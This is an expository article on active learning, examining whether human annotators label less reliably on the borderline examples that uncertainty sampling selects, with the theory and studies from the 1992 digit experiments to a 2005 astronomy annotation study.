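# How reliable human labels are on the borderline cases that active learning selects

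## What active learning selects and how label reliability is measured

Active learning is a way to train a machine-learning model with fewer labels. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, such as comments marked abusive or acceptable, or scans marked as showing a tumour or not. These labels are slow and expensive to collect, while unlabelled examples are often nearly free. In active learning, the model, or a rule based on it, selects the examples people should label next, usually those on which the model's prediction is least certain. The people who label the examples are called annotators, and they may be crowdworkers, trained labellers or experts.

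*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three idealized assumptions behind active learning: each example has a single true label, the annotator supplies that label without error, and all examples are equally difficult to label. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the same ideal as one all-knowing annotator who never gets tired. If the examples a model is uncertain about are also hard for people to label, these assumptions fail on the examples that active learning selects.

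That worry combines three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the selected examples are harder for people to label, whether the resulting errors make the trained model worse, and which labelling procedures reduce the damage. Answering the first does not answer the second, because annotators might disagree twice as often on selected examples and the model might still gain more from those labels than from labels on easy examples that it already classifies correctly.

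### The labelling loop

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) describes the usual cycle. A model trains on a small labelled set. A scoring rule then ranks the pool of unlabelled examples, and an annotator labels the top-ranked ones. A new model trains on the old and new labels together, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The examples in the pool are real, unlike those in a 1992 experiment on handwritten characters, where the model generated its own images and people could not recognise many of them.

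Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels a model needs. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) gives a toy example with 400 points in two clusters. A classifier trained on 30 random points reached 70% accuracy on the rest, while one trained on 30 points chosen for uncertainty reached 90%. On a real task, distinguishing baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 chosen labels gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for 30 random ones. Gal and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, starting with 20 images and adding ten at a time. Random selection needed 835 images to bring the test error down to 5%, while three rules based on the model's uncertainty needed between 295 and 355.

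Nobody labeled anything during the runs in these comparisons. The labels for the toy data came from the process that generated the points, and the others came from already labeled datasets, with the experimenters revealing each label when its example was selected. So the savings rest on the assumption that labels are as reliable for selected examples as for random ones.

### Rules for choosing examples

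Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the current model gives to label $y$ on example $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for its most probable and second most probable labels. Settles describes three common forms of uncertainty sampling:

- least confidence: choose the example with the largest $1 - p(y_1 \mid x)$
- margin: choose the example with the smallest $p(y_1 \mid x) - p(y_2 \mid x)$
- entropy: choose the example with the largest $-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 p(y \mid x)$

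With two labels, these rules always pick the example whose probability is closest to 0.5. That is also the example closest to the decision boundary, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability. A borderline case in this sense is an example near the current model's boundary, and people may or may not find it difficult.

With more than two labels, the rules can select different items. For example, one item might have label probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Margin sampling selects the first, because its margin is 0 and the second's is 0.1. Least confidence selects the second (0.6 against 0.5), and so does entropy (1.57 bits against 1).

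Query by committee trains several models on the same labels. The models end up with different parameters, and each votes on the label of every example in the pool. If $V(y)$ of the $C$ models vote for label $y$, a common score is the vote entropy, $-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C} \log_2 \frac{V(y)}{C}$, which is highest when the votes split most evenly. According to Settles, even committees of two or three models have worked well in practice.

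Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule that also takes account of how sure each member is. They called it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Its score is the mutual information between the unknown label and the model's parameters, meaning the amount that the label should reveal about which parameters are right. For a committee with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_C$ it comes to

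$$I(x) = H\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} p_c(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} H\left[p_c(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The term on the left is the uncertainty of the committee's average prediction, and the term on the right is the average uncertainty of its members. The score is high only when the average is uncertain while the members are confident, which means that they contradict one another. Gal and colleagues obtained such a committee from a single neural network by switching off random parts of it on each pass, a technique called dropout, and counting each pass as a member.

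### Ambiguity and model ignorance

BALD's subtraction separates two reasons for a prediction of 0.5. Ambiguity is uncertainty that remains however much data the model sees, because the example supports more than one label. Model ignorance is uncertainty that more labels would remove, because the model has not yet learned the distinction. (Technical papers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.) Ten committee members can arrive at the same average in quite different ways:

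| Probability of "positive" from ten members | Entropy of the average | Vote entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten give 0.5 | 1 bit | arbitrary, since every vote is a tie | 0 |
| five give 0.49, five give 0.51 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| five give 0, five give 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When every member gives 0.5, the average and each member both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information, which is the difference between them, is 0. The members agree that the two labels are equally likely. When half the members give 0 and half give 1, the average again has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A label for that example would rule out half the committee. Uncertainty sampling uses only the average, so it scores the two examples the same. Counting votes doesn't fully solve this problem, because members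 that give 0.49 and 0.51 are both close to 0.5 but vote for different labels.

Houlsby and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the decision boundary. Entropy sampling and vote-counting committees performed poorly there, but BALD did not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) later proposed a general principle of selecting examples by the part of their uncertainty that labels can reduce. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, adds that when ambiguity dominates, measuring more about each example is more promising than labelling additional ones.

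It is less clear how much this distinction matters on ordinary data. On MNIST, BALD needed 335 images to reach 5% error, entropy sampling needed 355, and least confidence needed 295. Houlsby and colleagues found that entropy sampling kept pace with BALD on many real datasets, and inferred that those datasets were mostly free of noise. If they are right, the rules perform similarly on benchmarks with few contested examples, and those benchmarks are a poor guide to a task such as judging abuse. The estimate can also fail because committee members trained on the same few labels may all have the same gaps, in which case the score is low even though they still have more to learn.

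Gruber and colleagues divide the differences between annotators into mistakes and human label variation, which is disagreement that reflects real differences in interpretation or values. When annotators split evenly for good reasons, a predicted probability of 0.5 is correct, but entropy sampling treats it as a gap in the model's knowledge and keeps selecting similar examples.

### The model's boundary and the people's boundary

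The model's boundary depends on its current parameters, and after a few dozen labels it can be far from where people would draw the line. In the toy case from Settles, the best possible boundary is a vertical line at zero. Suppose an early classifier's boundary instead cuts through the middle of the left cluster. A point at −2 then sits on the model's boundary and goes to the annotator. But that point belongs to the left class with a probability above 99.9%, and anyone who knows the task would label it without hesitation.

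As training continues, if the model has the information it needs, its boundary should move towards the one people draw, and the selected examples should get harder for both. A model can also be confident where people disagree. For example, a classifier may give a confident score to a sarcastic insult that people argue over, and uncertainty sampling then won't select it.

Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning*, measured how hard the selected examples were for a classifier. They trained a separate classifier on the test set and recorded its accuracy on each selected batch, treating low accuracy as a sign of difficulty. On all six real tasks, its average accuracy was lower on least-confidence batches than on random ones. It scored 92.3% against 97.6% on MNIST, and 55.6% against 69.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Some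 of these averages had wide spreads. In a synthetic test, least-confidence sampling selected fewer noisy points than random sampling did, although the researchers had expected uncertainty sampling to collect more of them. Half the clusters in the pool held points with randomly assigned labels, and these points made up 38.9% of the least-confidence picks and 50.3% of the random ones. In a version with more features, the figures were 25.6% and 35.0%. Active learning therefore commonly favours hard examples, but not always, and difficulty for a classifier is only a proxy for difficulty for a person.

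Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt also built a rule that discounts ambiguity using a classifier trained on all the labels, which nobody has in practice. They report that the rule equalled or beat plain least-confidence sampling on every real task, even though the batches it selected were easy for the separate classifier, whose accuracy on them ranged from 88.8% to 98.9%. An example can therefore be worth labelling even if it doesn't lie on the final boundary.

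When selection favours contested examples, annotators can disagree on much of a batch even if most of the pool is clear. Suppose that 10% of a pool is contested, and that two annotators disagree on 40% of the contested examples and 5% of the clear ones. A random batch then has an expected disagreement rate of 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 8.5%. If selection fills half the batch with contested examples, the rate rises to 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.05, or 22.5%. This increase comes entirely from the larger share of contested examples, since the annotators and the difficulty of each example stay the same.

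Disagreement is not the same as error. If every example has one right answer, and the two annotators err independently and equally often on examples of the same kind, those disagreement rates correspond to about 5% and 15% wrong labels. This conversion is meaningless if the contested examples have no single right answer.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same example the same label. Its simplest measure, percentage agreement, divides the number of examples on which two annotators match by the number they both labelled. But annotators can match by chance, especially when one label dominates. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) gives the standard example. If 95% of items belong to one category, two annotators who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items, so an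 observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, compares how much the annotators disagreed ($D_o$) with how much they would disagree by chance ($D_e$). It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can weight small disagreements less than large ones.

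Alpha and kappa differ slightly even with two annotators, unordered labels and no missing data. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) treats them as equivalent under those conditions, but a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, derives the difference. Alpha pools all the annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement, which brings it close to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. The difference matters little in practice. In the survey's example of 100 utterances with 70% agreement, kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341.

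Content analysts conventionally treat agreement coefficients above 0.8 as good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

Class balance matters a great deal here, because selection can change it. In a pool where violations are rare, 5% of examples might be positive, while near the decision boundary half of them might be. Suppose that annotators agree on 94% of a random batch and on 80% of a selected one, and that both use the positive label equally often:

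| | Random batch | Selected batch |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 5% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 80% |
| Agreement by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The selected batch has lower raw agreement than the random batch but higher kappa. In the random batch of 1,000 examples, each annotator marks 50 as positive, but they agree on only 20 of these. In the selected batch, each marks 500 as positive and they agree on 400. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other matches, which is 20 of 50 in the random batch. They defend this result because annotators who use the common label indiscriminately also have high raw agreement.

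Gwet's AC1, which James describes as an alternative for skewed data, reverses the order, giving about 0.93 for the random batch and 0.60 for the selected one. The earlier arithmetic also shows that kappa can be misleading on its own. If the batch with 8.5% disagreement had 5% positives and the batch with 22.5% disagreement had 50%, kappa would rise from 0.11 to 0.55 while disagreement nearly tripled. Comparing selected with random examples therefore requires the raw agreement and label frequencies as well as the coefficient.

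High agreement does not make labels correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two annotators can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Agreement coefficients also assume that annotators work independently. If they see the model's prediction before labeling, their agreement can rise without any improvement in the labels.

### Why labels are unreliable

A low coefficient does not show why labels disagree. James mentions unclear instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes. Settles adds that some examples are hard for both people and machines, and that people get distracted and tired.

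Several of these causes should have more effect near the line that people themselves draw between categories. Unclear rules do the most harm there because written policies tend to cover the clear cases and leave each annotator to decide the rest. Ambiguous examples fall there almost by definition. A smudged digit may be a four or a nine, and a remark without its context may be a joke or a threat. Annotators who understand both the rule and the example may still disagree because their values differ, for instance about how much offence is too much. Relabelling (collecting more labels for an example that already has one) will produce a majority in all these situations, but the majority may only reflect which reading was more popular among the people asked.

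Other causes have more to do with working conditions. Slips, such as a wrong keystroke, can happen on any example, and relabelling catches many of them. Fatigue builds up over a session, and a long run of difficult examples might speed it up. Anchoring is the pull of a suggestion seen beforehand, such as the model's guess, and annotators with no firm view of an example are less able to resist it.

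These problems arise in current AI development with two kinds of model, safety classifiers and reward models. A safety classifier classifies content, such as an advertisement or a message to a chatbot, by whether it breaks a safety policy. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model. It learns from preference pairs, in which an annotator has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt.

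The same selection rules apply to preference pairs. Houlsby and colleagues treated the choice between two items $u$ and $v$ as a classification problem in which the probability of preferring $u$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $f(u) - f(v)$. The Bradley–Terry model common in reward modelling has the same structure, and the difference between a reward model's scores is the reward margin. At a margin of zero the probability is 0.5, so uncertainty sampling selects pairs that the model scores similarly. The two responses may be equally good, or the model may not yet have learned what distinguishes them.

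## Handwritten digits in 1992: questions people could not answer

In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), Baum proposed training neural networks with an algorithm that could request the label of any input, including one it had constructed itself. Baum expected such labels to be available for most practical problems, for instance from a human expert. When Kevin Lang and Baum tried this with handwritten digits, the people involved could not supply usable labels.

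### Blurs between two digits

Baum and Lang's procedure, described in *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, starts with two training examples from different classes, such as images of a 5 and a 7. The label has to change somewhere on the straight line between them. The algorithm constructs the midpoint by averaging the two images pixel by pixel, then requests a label for it. If the answer is 5, the change must lie between the midpoint and the 7, so the algorithm next queries the middle of that half. Each answer halves the part of the line where the change could be.

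The result is one point on the flat surface that one hidden unit of the network has to represent. For an image with $n$ pixels, $n$ such points are needed to fix the surface. A 16-by-16 image has 256 pixels, so at ten halvings per point, one hidden unit requires more than 2,500 questions.

When a computer program supplied the labels, the procedure reached 99% accuracy on two artificial tasks in an hour and a half, while standard training had stalled at 90% after 150 hours.

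*Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used* (Lang and Baum, 1992) reported what happened when people answered a learning algorithm's questions about handwritten digits. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) write in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that the answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. Ko's lecture slides, *Active Learning* (2016), describe the images as artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbols. Neither account gives an error rate, so they are evidence that the method failed, but not of how unreliable the labels were.

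The questions seem to have been hard to answer for two reasons. Averaging a 5 and a 7 pixel by pixel produces two faint digits on top of each other, which nobody would write. The repeated halving also leads to the boundary between the digits. After ten steps, the two remaining endpoints differ by about a thousandth of the original difference, which is probably too little for anyone to see. Better images would help only with the first problem. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people were inconsistent about exactly where even ordinary concepts end.

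The search also cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose examples lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the label changes at 0.4. If the annotator gets the first question wrong, at 0.5, the search continues between 0.5 and 1. Even if every later answer is right, it ends at 0.5. The final error is 0.1, the distance between the mislabelled point and the true boundary. So in this kind of search, a single wrong answer causes a larger final error when the example is easy than when it is borderline.

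### Choosing real examples from a pool

In 1994 David Lewis and William Gale proposed uncertainty sampling for text classifiers. Their model selected existing documents from a pool, so every question was about something that a person had written and another person could read. (Constructed queries had theoretical critics too. Freund, Seung and colleagues doubted the general relevance of the positive results, since each one applied only to a particular class of concepts.)

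Drawing queries from a pool of real examples avoids meaningless images, but whether it also avoids borderline cases depends on the data. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) studied a model in which answers near the boundary may be wrong or "don't care", but real examples never fall there. They proved that an extension of Baum's algorithm can still learn a region bounded by two flat surfaces under these conditions. In this model, a learner restricted to a pool would never ask an unanswerable question.

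Clearly written digits may come close to this, because people seldom write a shape midway between a 5 and a 7. Abusive comments almost certainly don't, because the pool itself contains comments that fall between insult and joke. For data like these comments, *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) describes most active learning strategies as "noise seeking", because the most informative examples are typically also the most prone to noise.

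### Marking where a row of images changes class

Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, also used constructed images but asked annotators a different question. They trained a generative network, which turns points in an abstract space into realistic images. For each image that uncertainty sampling selected, they drew a line through its point in that space, at right angles to the model's current boundary, and generated a row of images along the line. In such a row, a 0 might gradually become an 8. The annotator marked where the class changed. Annotators could therefore compare neighbouring images, whereas Lang and Baum's had to name a single indistinct image.

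Ten people each marked the same ten rows of images for each of three tasks: telling 0 from 8 in MNIST, telling 0 from 8 in photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and telling shoes from handbags. Their marks deviated from the average by about four images on MNIST, one on SVHN and nine on shoes and handbags. They saw no change of class in 8 of the 30 rows, five of which showed shoes and handbags.

The researchers also compared a human annotator with a classifier trained on all the true labels. The table gives the average test accuracy of the model being trained over the first ten questions.

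| Task | Annotator | Ordinary labels | Boundary marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | human | 85% | 88% |
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | machine | 89% | 91% |
| SVHN, 0 or 8 | human | 57% | 58% |
| SVHN, 0 or 8 | machine | 63% | 64% |
| Shoes or bags | human | 81% | 82% |
| Shoes or bags | machine | 87% | 88% |

With a human annotator, boundary marks added one to three points, and only the MNIST gain was statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the marks, because that method also collected an ordinary label for the selected image. Replacing the human with the machine added three to six points. Human error may not explain all of that gap. Huijser and van Gemert suggest that the machine did better because it was the same type of classifier as the model in training, so its labels suited that model perfectly.

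In a longer test with 150 questions answered by a machine, Huijser and van Gemert added random errors to the marks. The advantage over ordinary labels disappeared when the errors reached a standard deviation of four images on the two digit tasks, or five on shoes and bags. By that standard, people were comfortably accurate enough only on SVHN. The method also needs material that people can take in at a glance, and Huijser and van Gemert expect that finding the change in a row of texts would be quite difficult.

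### What noise near the boundary costs

The theory of active learning has a precise version of the worry about borderline cases. Put the examples on a line from 0 to 1 again, with the boundary at $\theta$, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an annotator gives example $x$ the label 1. This probability is below one half to the left of $\theta$ and at least one half to the right. Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, describe how reliable the labels are near the boundary with a noise exponent $k$:

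$$|\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}| \ge c\,|x - \theta|^{k-1}$$

*Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) sets out Tsybakov's noise condition, which covers two cases. If $k = 1$, every label is better than a coin flip by at least a fixed amount $c$, however close the example is to the boundary. This case is called bounded noise, or Massart noise. If $k$ is larger than 1, labels may approach a coin flip at the boundary, and the region of nearly worthless labels widens as $k$ grows.

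The measure of success is excess error, the classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. Castro and Nowak show that with $n$ labels, excess error falls as $n^{-k/(2k-1)}$ for random selection and, ignoring logarithmic factors, as $n^{-k/(2k-2)}$ for active learning when $k$ is above 1.

A rough calculation explains these exponents. At distance $d$ from the boundary, a label's chance of being right exceeds one half by about $d^{k-1}$, and detecting a bias of that size takes about $1/d^{2k-2}$ labels. (With $k = 2$ and $c = 1$, annotators are right 60% of the time at a distance of 0.1 and 51% of the time at 0.01, where it takes roughly 10,000 labels to distinguish their answers from coin flips.) An active learner can spend nearly all its $n$ labels close to the boundary, so it can locate the boundary to within $d \approx n^{-1/(2k-2)}$. With random selection, only about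 $nd$ of the labels land within distance $d$, which gives $d \approx n^{-1/(2k-1)}$. In both cases the classifier is wrong on a stretch of width $d$. Each wrong decision there adds only about $d^{k-1}$ to the error, because even the best classifier is nearly guessing. The excess error is therefore about $d^k$, and substituting the two values of $d$ gives the two rates.

The table shows the rates for several exponents and the number of labels needed for an excess error of 1%. The counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their ratios are meaningful.

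| Noise exponent $k$ | Active learning | Random selection | Labels for 1%, active | Labels for 1%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | $n^{-1}$ | a handful | 100 |
| 1.5 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | 22 | 460 |
| 2 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{-3/5}$ | 460 | 2,200 |
| very large | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |

To reach an excess error of $\epsilon$, random selection needs about $(1/\epsilon)^{1/k}$ times as many labels as active learning. Active learning's advantage shrinks as $k$ grows because the labels of the examples it selects become less informative. Some advantage remains at any finite $k$ because locating the boundary requires labels from near it, and random selection supplies few.

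In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak argue that $k = 2$ is probably the usual case in practice, since any imprecision in measuring the examples smooths a sudden jump into a slope. If that is also true of human labels, noise that depends on difficulty greatly reduces active learning's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

The same paper extends the result to many dimensions. The proportional saving stays the same, but the number of labels needed can become impractically large. With $k = 2$, eleven dimensions and a boundary of modest smoothness, the formulas give about $10^{12}$ labels for active learning and $10^{13}$ for random selection. Models that learn from a few hundred labels must rely on structure that this worst-case analysis leaves out.

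### Assumptions that annotators break

These rates assume that every label is an independent draw, which is probably the most doubtful of their assumptions about annotators. Ten thousand labels can reveal a 51% bias only if their errors are unrelated. Angluin and colleagues call an error persistent if repeating the question always brings the same answer. Annotators who misunderstand a rule make errors much like that, and relabelling doesn't remove them because they recur across similar examples and perhaps across everyone who had the same training. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* covers an extreme version of this problem, in which most of the crowd may answer adversarially, and its remedy is limited access to a trusted source whose labels are always correct.

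The theory also assumes that the right boundary is where annotators split evenly. Suppose a policy puts the line at 0.40, but annotators give people the benefit of the doubt and split evenly at 0.45. Active learning will quickly converge on 0.45. If the examples are evenly spread, 5% will be on the wrong side however many labels anyone buys. Random selection would reach the same wrong boundary more slowly.

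If errors can fall anywhere, most of the speed-up may disappear. Balcan and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $\eta^2/\epsilon^2$ labels for any active learner, where $\eta$ now stands for the share of labels that the best classifier in the permitted class gets wrong, and $\epsilon$ is how close the learner must get to that classifier's error rate. With $\eta$ at 10%, getting within one percentage point takes at least on the order of 100 labels, and getting within a tenth of a point takes at least on the order of 10,000.

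Castro and Nowak also assume a pool so dense that the learner can find an example at any point it needs. Their algorithm must be given the noise parameters, which are "never known in practice", according to *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017). Later algorithms work without those parameters. All of these results assume that an annotator's reliability stays the same during the work, though fatigue or practice, for instance, could change it.

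### Annotators who can answer "I don't know"

All the rates above are for annotators who must pick a label even when they have no idea. Prompted by the 1992 failure, Angluin and colleagues analysed a model in which an annotator may answer "I don't know" about a limited set of inputs. In one version, the final classifier may label those inputs either way. Its label for a blur between a 5 and a 7 hardly matters, because nobody could be sure which digit it was.

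Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, went further and used the refusals as data. They assume that people abstain more often the closer an example is to the boundary. Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly queries the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along it. If people abstain significantly more often at the midpoint than at the left-hand point, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm discards the leftmost quarter. It applies the same test on the right, and it also compares the ordinary labels in case they show sooner which quarter to discard.

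Yan and colleagues compare two annotators who fail to give an informative label equally often. At distance $d$ from the boundary, one gives a random label with probability up to $1 - d$, and the other abstains with that probability but never gives a wrong label. Locating the boundary to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ questions with the first annotator and $1/\epsilon$ with the second, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 questions versus 100. The first annotator requires more questions because a random label, unlike an abstention, can mislead the learner.

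This is a good theoretical argument for giving annotators an "unsure" option, but it depends on why they use that option. If abstentions are equally common throughout a stretch around the boundary, they don't show where in that stretch the boundary lies, and the algorithm has to rely on the noisy labels. The same would presumably happen if people abstained because a comment was long or in unfamiliar slang. The first annotator's problem would also return if people guessed when they should abstain.

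Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, drop the assumption that annotators never change. In their example, a person sorting web pages into basketball and everything else can't decide where to put a page selling basketball jerseys. After seeing several similar pages, the person settles on a rule and applies it from then on. Kulesza and colleagues had observed people doing this in earlier experiments.

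In the formal model, the annotator at first abstains on every example from an unfamiliar region. Each new example from the region has a probability $\beta$ of triggering an "epiphany", after which the annotator labels the whole region correctly. Waiting for the epiphany adds on the order of $1/\beta$ questions per region in the worst case. For an annotator who needs about twenty jersey pages to decide, $\beta$ is about 0.05.

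The number of extra questions the learner must ask depends on where the annotator is unsure. Huang and colleagues simulated a boundary at 0.5. When the annotator was initially unsure between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra questions grew almost in proportion to $1/\beta$. When the annotator was initially unsure between 0.7 and 0.9, $\beta$ made almost no difference, because the learner soon stopped asking about that region.

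They then simulated the task of telling 5s from other digits in MNIST, with an annotator who at first could not classify one digit. When that digit was 1, which is easy to tell from a 5, active learning needed far fewer labels than random selection at every value of $\beta$. When the digit was 3, which is easily confused with a 5, active learning needed as many labels as random selection if epiphanies were rare.

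## Astronomy abstracts in 2005: agreement and labelling time on selected sentences

The rates in the theory depend on how fast labels get worse near the boundary, which has to be measured. Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) made an early attempt in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*. They compared two people's agreement on the sentences that active learning would have selected with their agreement on a random sample.

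### Two students and 1,000 random sentences

The task was named entity recognition, which means finding phrases in a text that name things of a given kind. The texts were abstracts of radio-astronomy papers, and the entities were of four kinds: instrument names, names of celestial objects, types of object (such as radio-loud quasars) and spectral features (such as broad emission lines). Two PhD students in astrophysics each labelled the same 1,000 sentences, drawn at random from the pool.

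The two students gave the same label to 97.2% of tokens (words and punctuation marks), and kappa was 0.925. But most tokens lie outside any entity and are easy to label correctly. The stricter pairwise F-score counts a match only when both students marked a phrase with the same start, end and type. It is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of phrases the two students marked, and it was 85.5 out of 100.

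Hachey and colleagues then ranked the sentences by how strongly two models disagreed about them. Both models trained on the same data, but each used a different half of the available features. Two of the three ranking scores start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for a token. If one model gives label $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the other gives it $q(x)$, the divergence is

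$$D(p \| q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If one model assigns two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If both models assign 0.5 to each, the divergence is zero, so this measure, like BALD, gives a low score to tokens that are ambiguous to both models. One ranking used the average divergence over the sentence, and another used the highest divergence of any token. The third used the F-complement, which is one minus the F-score between the two models' labellings.

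The students labelled a random sample, and the sentences were ranked only afterwards, so a tiring run of hard sentences cannot explain lower agreement at the top of the ranking. This order also meant that one set of labels could be used for all three selection scores. But it can't show how the students would have coped with a batch of only hard sentences.

### Weak correlations with agreement

The table shows the sentence-level correlations of each selection score with the students' agreement and labelling time. The columns marked "with entities" leave out sentences in which neither student marked anything.

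| Selection score | Agreement, all sentences | Agreement, with entities | Time per token, all sentences | Time per token, with entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence | −0.090 | −0.042 | 0.157 | 0.216 |
| Highest divergence | −0.145 | −0.092 | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| F-complement | −0.143 | −0.101 | 0.082 | 0.106 |

Agreement between annotators falls as the models' disagreement rises, whichever score is used, but the relationship is weak. The strongest correlation, −0.145, accounts for about 2% of the variation in agreement. With 1,000 sentences, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.06 in either direction, so it could explain the −0.042 for average divergence. Part of the overall relationship comes from sentences without entities, which are easy for both models and people.

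These correlations probably understate how much agreement drops on the sentences active learning selects. Agreement on a single sentence is very noisy, since a sentence with one entity scores either 1 or 0, and this noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Active learning also takes only the top of the ranking, where the students' agreement was visibly lower on all three scores. The drop was still moderate. Every F-score that Hachey and colleagues plot for the top-ranked sets lies between 0.76 and 0.86, so agreement was at most about ten points lower on the selected sentences.

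### Disagreements about where a phrase ends

The students rarely disagreed about what kind of thing a phrase named. Phrase boundaries accounted for 95.4% of their disagreements in the full set and 97.4% in the 100 sentences with the highest average divergence. For instance, one student might mark "radio continuum emission at 1.47 GHz" as a spectral feature while the other marks only "radio continuum emission".

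The breakdown by entity type also suggests that agreement fell mainly because the ranking selected more spectral features, which were hard to label consistently in both sets. By the researchers' way of counting phrases, disagreements rose from 13.5% of the total in the full set to about 16% in the top 100, and spectral features account for nearly all of that increase. They made up 28% of the total in the full set and 35% in the top 100. Their rate of boundary disagreements changed little, from 31 per 100 agreements in the full set to 33 in the top 100.

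A written rule on whether a frequency belongs to the phrase might remove many of these disagreements.

### Labelling time and sentence length

Annotators took longer per token to label sentences that scored high on average divergence or F-complement, while highest divergence made no difference to the time. Hachey and colleagues divided each labelling time by sentence length because their scores favour sentences of different lengths, but they still call length and the number of entities "somewhat confounding factors".

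The confounding could work in both directions. A long sentence is more likely to contain a token with very high divergence, but its time per token would look short because the fixed effort of starting a sentence is spread over more words. Average divergence probably favours sentences packed with entities, because easy tokens would lower the average, and these sentences take longer simply because there is more to mark. The extra time is real in either case, but it is weaker evidence than the agreement figures that each decision was harder.

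### The live experiment

Hachey and colleagues also ran active learning with live labelling, in which the same two students labelled batches of 50 sentences chosen by average divergence. The model reached an F-score of 76 on test abstracts after about 24,000 tokens of training data, 38.5% fewer than the roughly 39,000 it needed with random sentences. This comparison includes the effect of any mistakes the students made on the selected sentences, whereas most reported reductions come from simulations that reuse existing labels.

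Selected tokens would have had to take about 1.6 times as long to label as random ones to cancel out the benefit of labelling fewer tokens. The average times that Hachey and colleagues plot differ by a factor of less than 1.5 across the scale, so active learning probably still reduced labelling time. The reduction may be larger than the token counts suggest, because they seem to include roughly 15,000 tokens from the 50 abstracts that the students had labelled to start the system. Without those, active learning needed about 9,000 new tokens, compared with 24,000 for random selection.

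These results come from two annotators, one specialised subject and a single live run with models from 2005. The selected sentences were somewhat harder to label, but using them still produced a better model.

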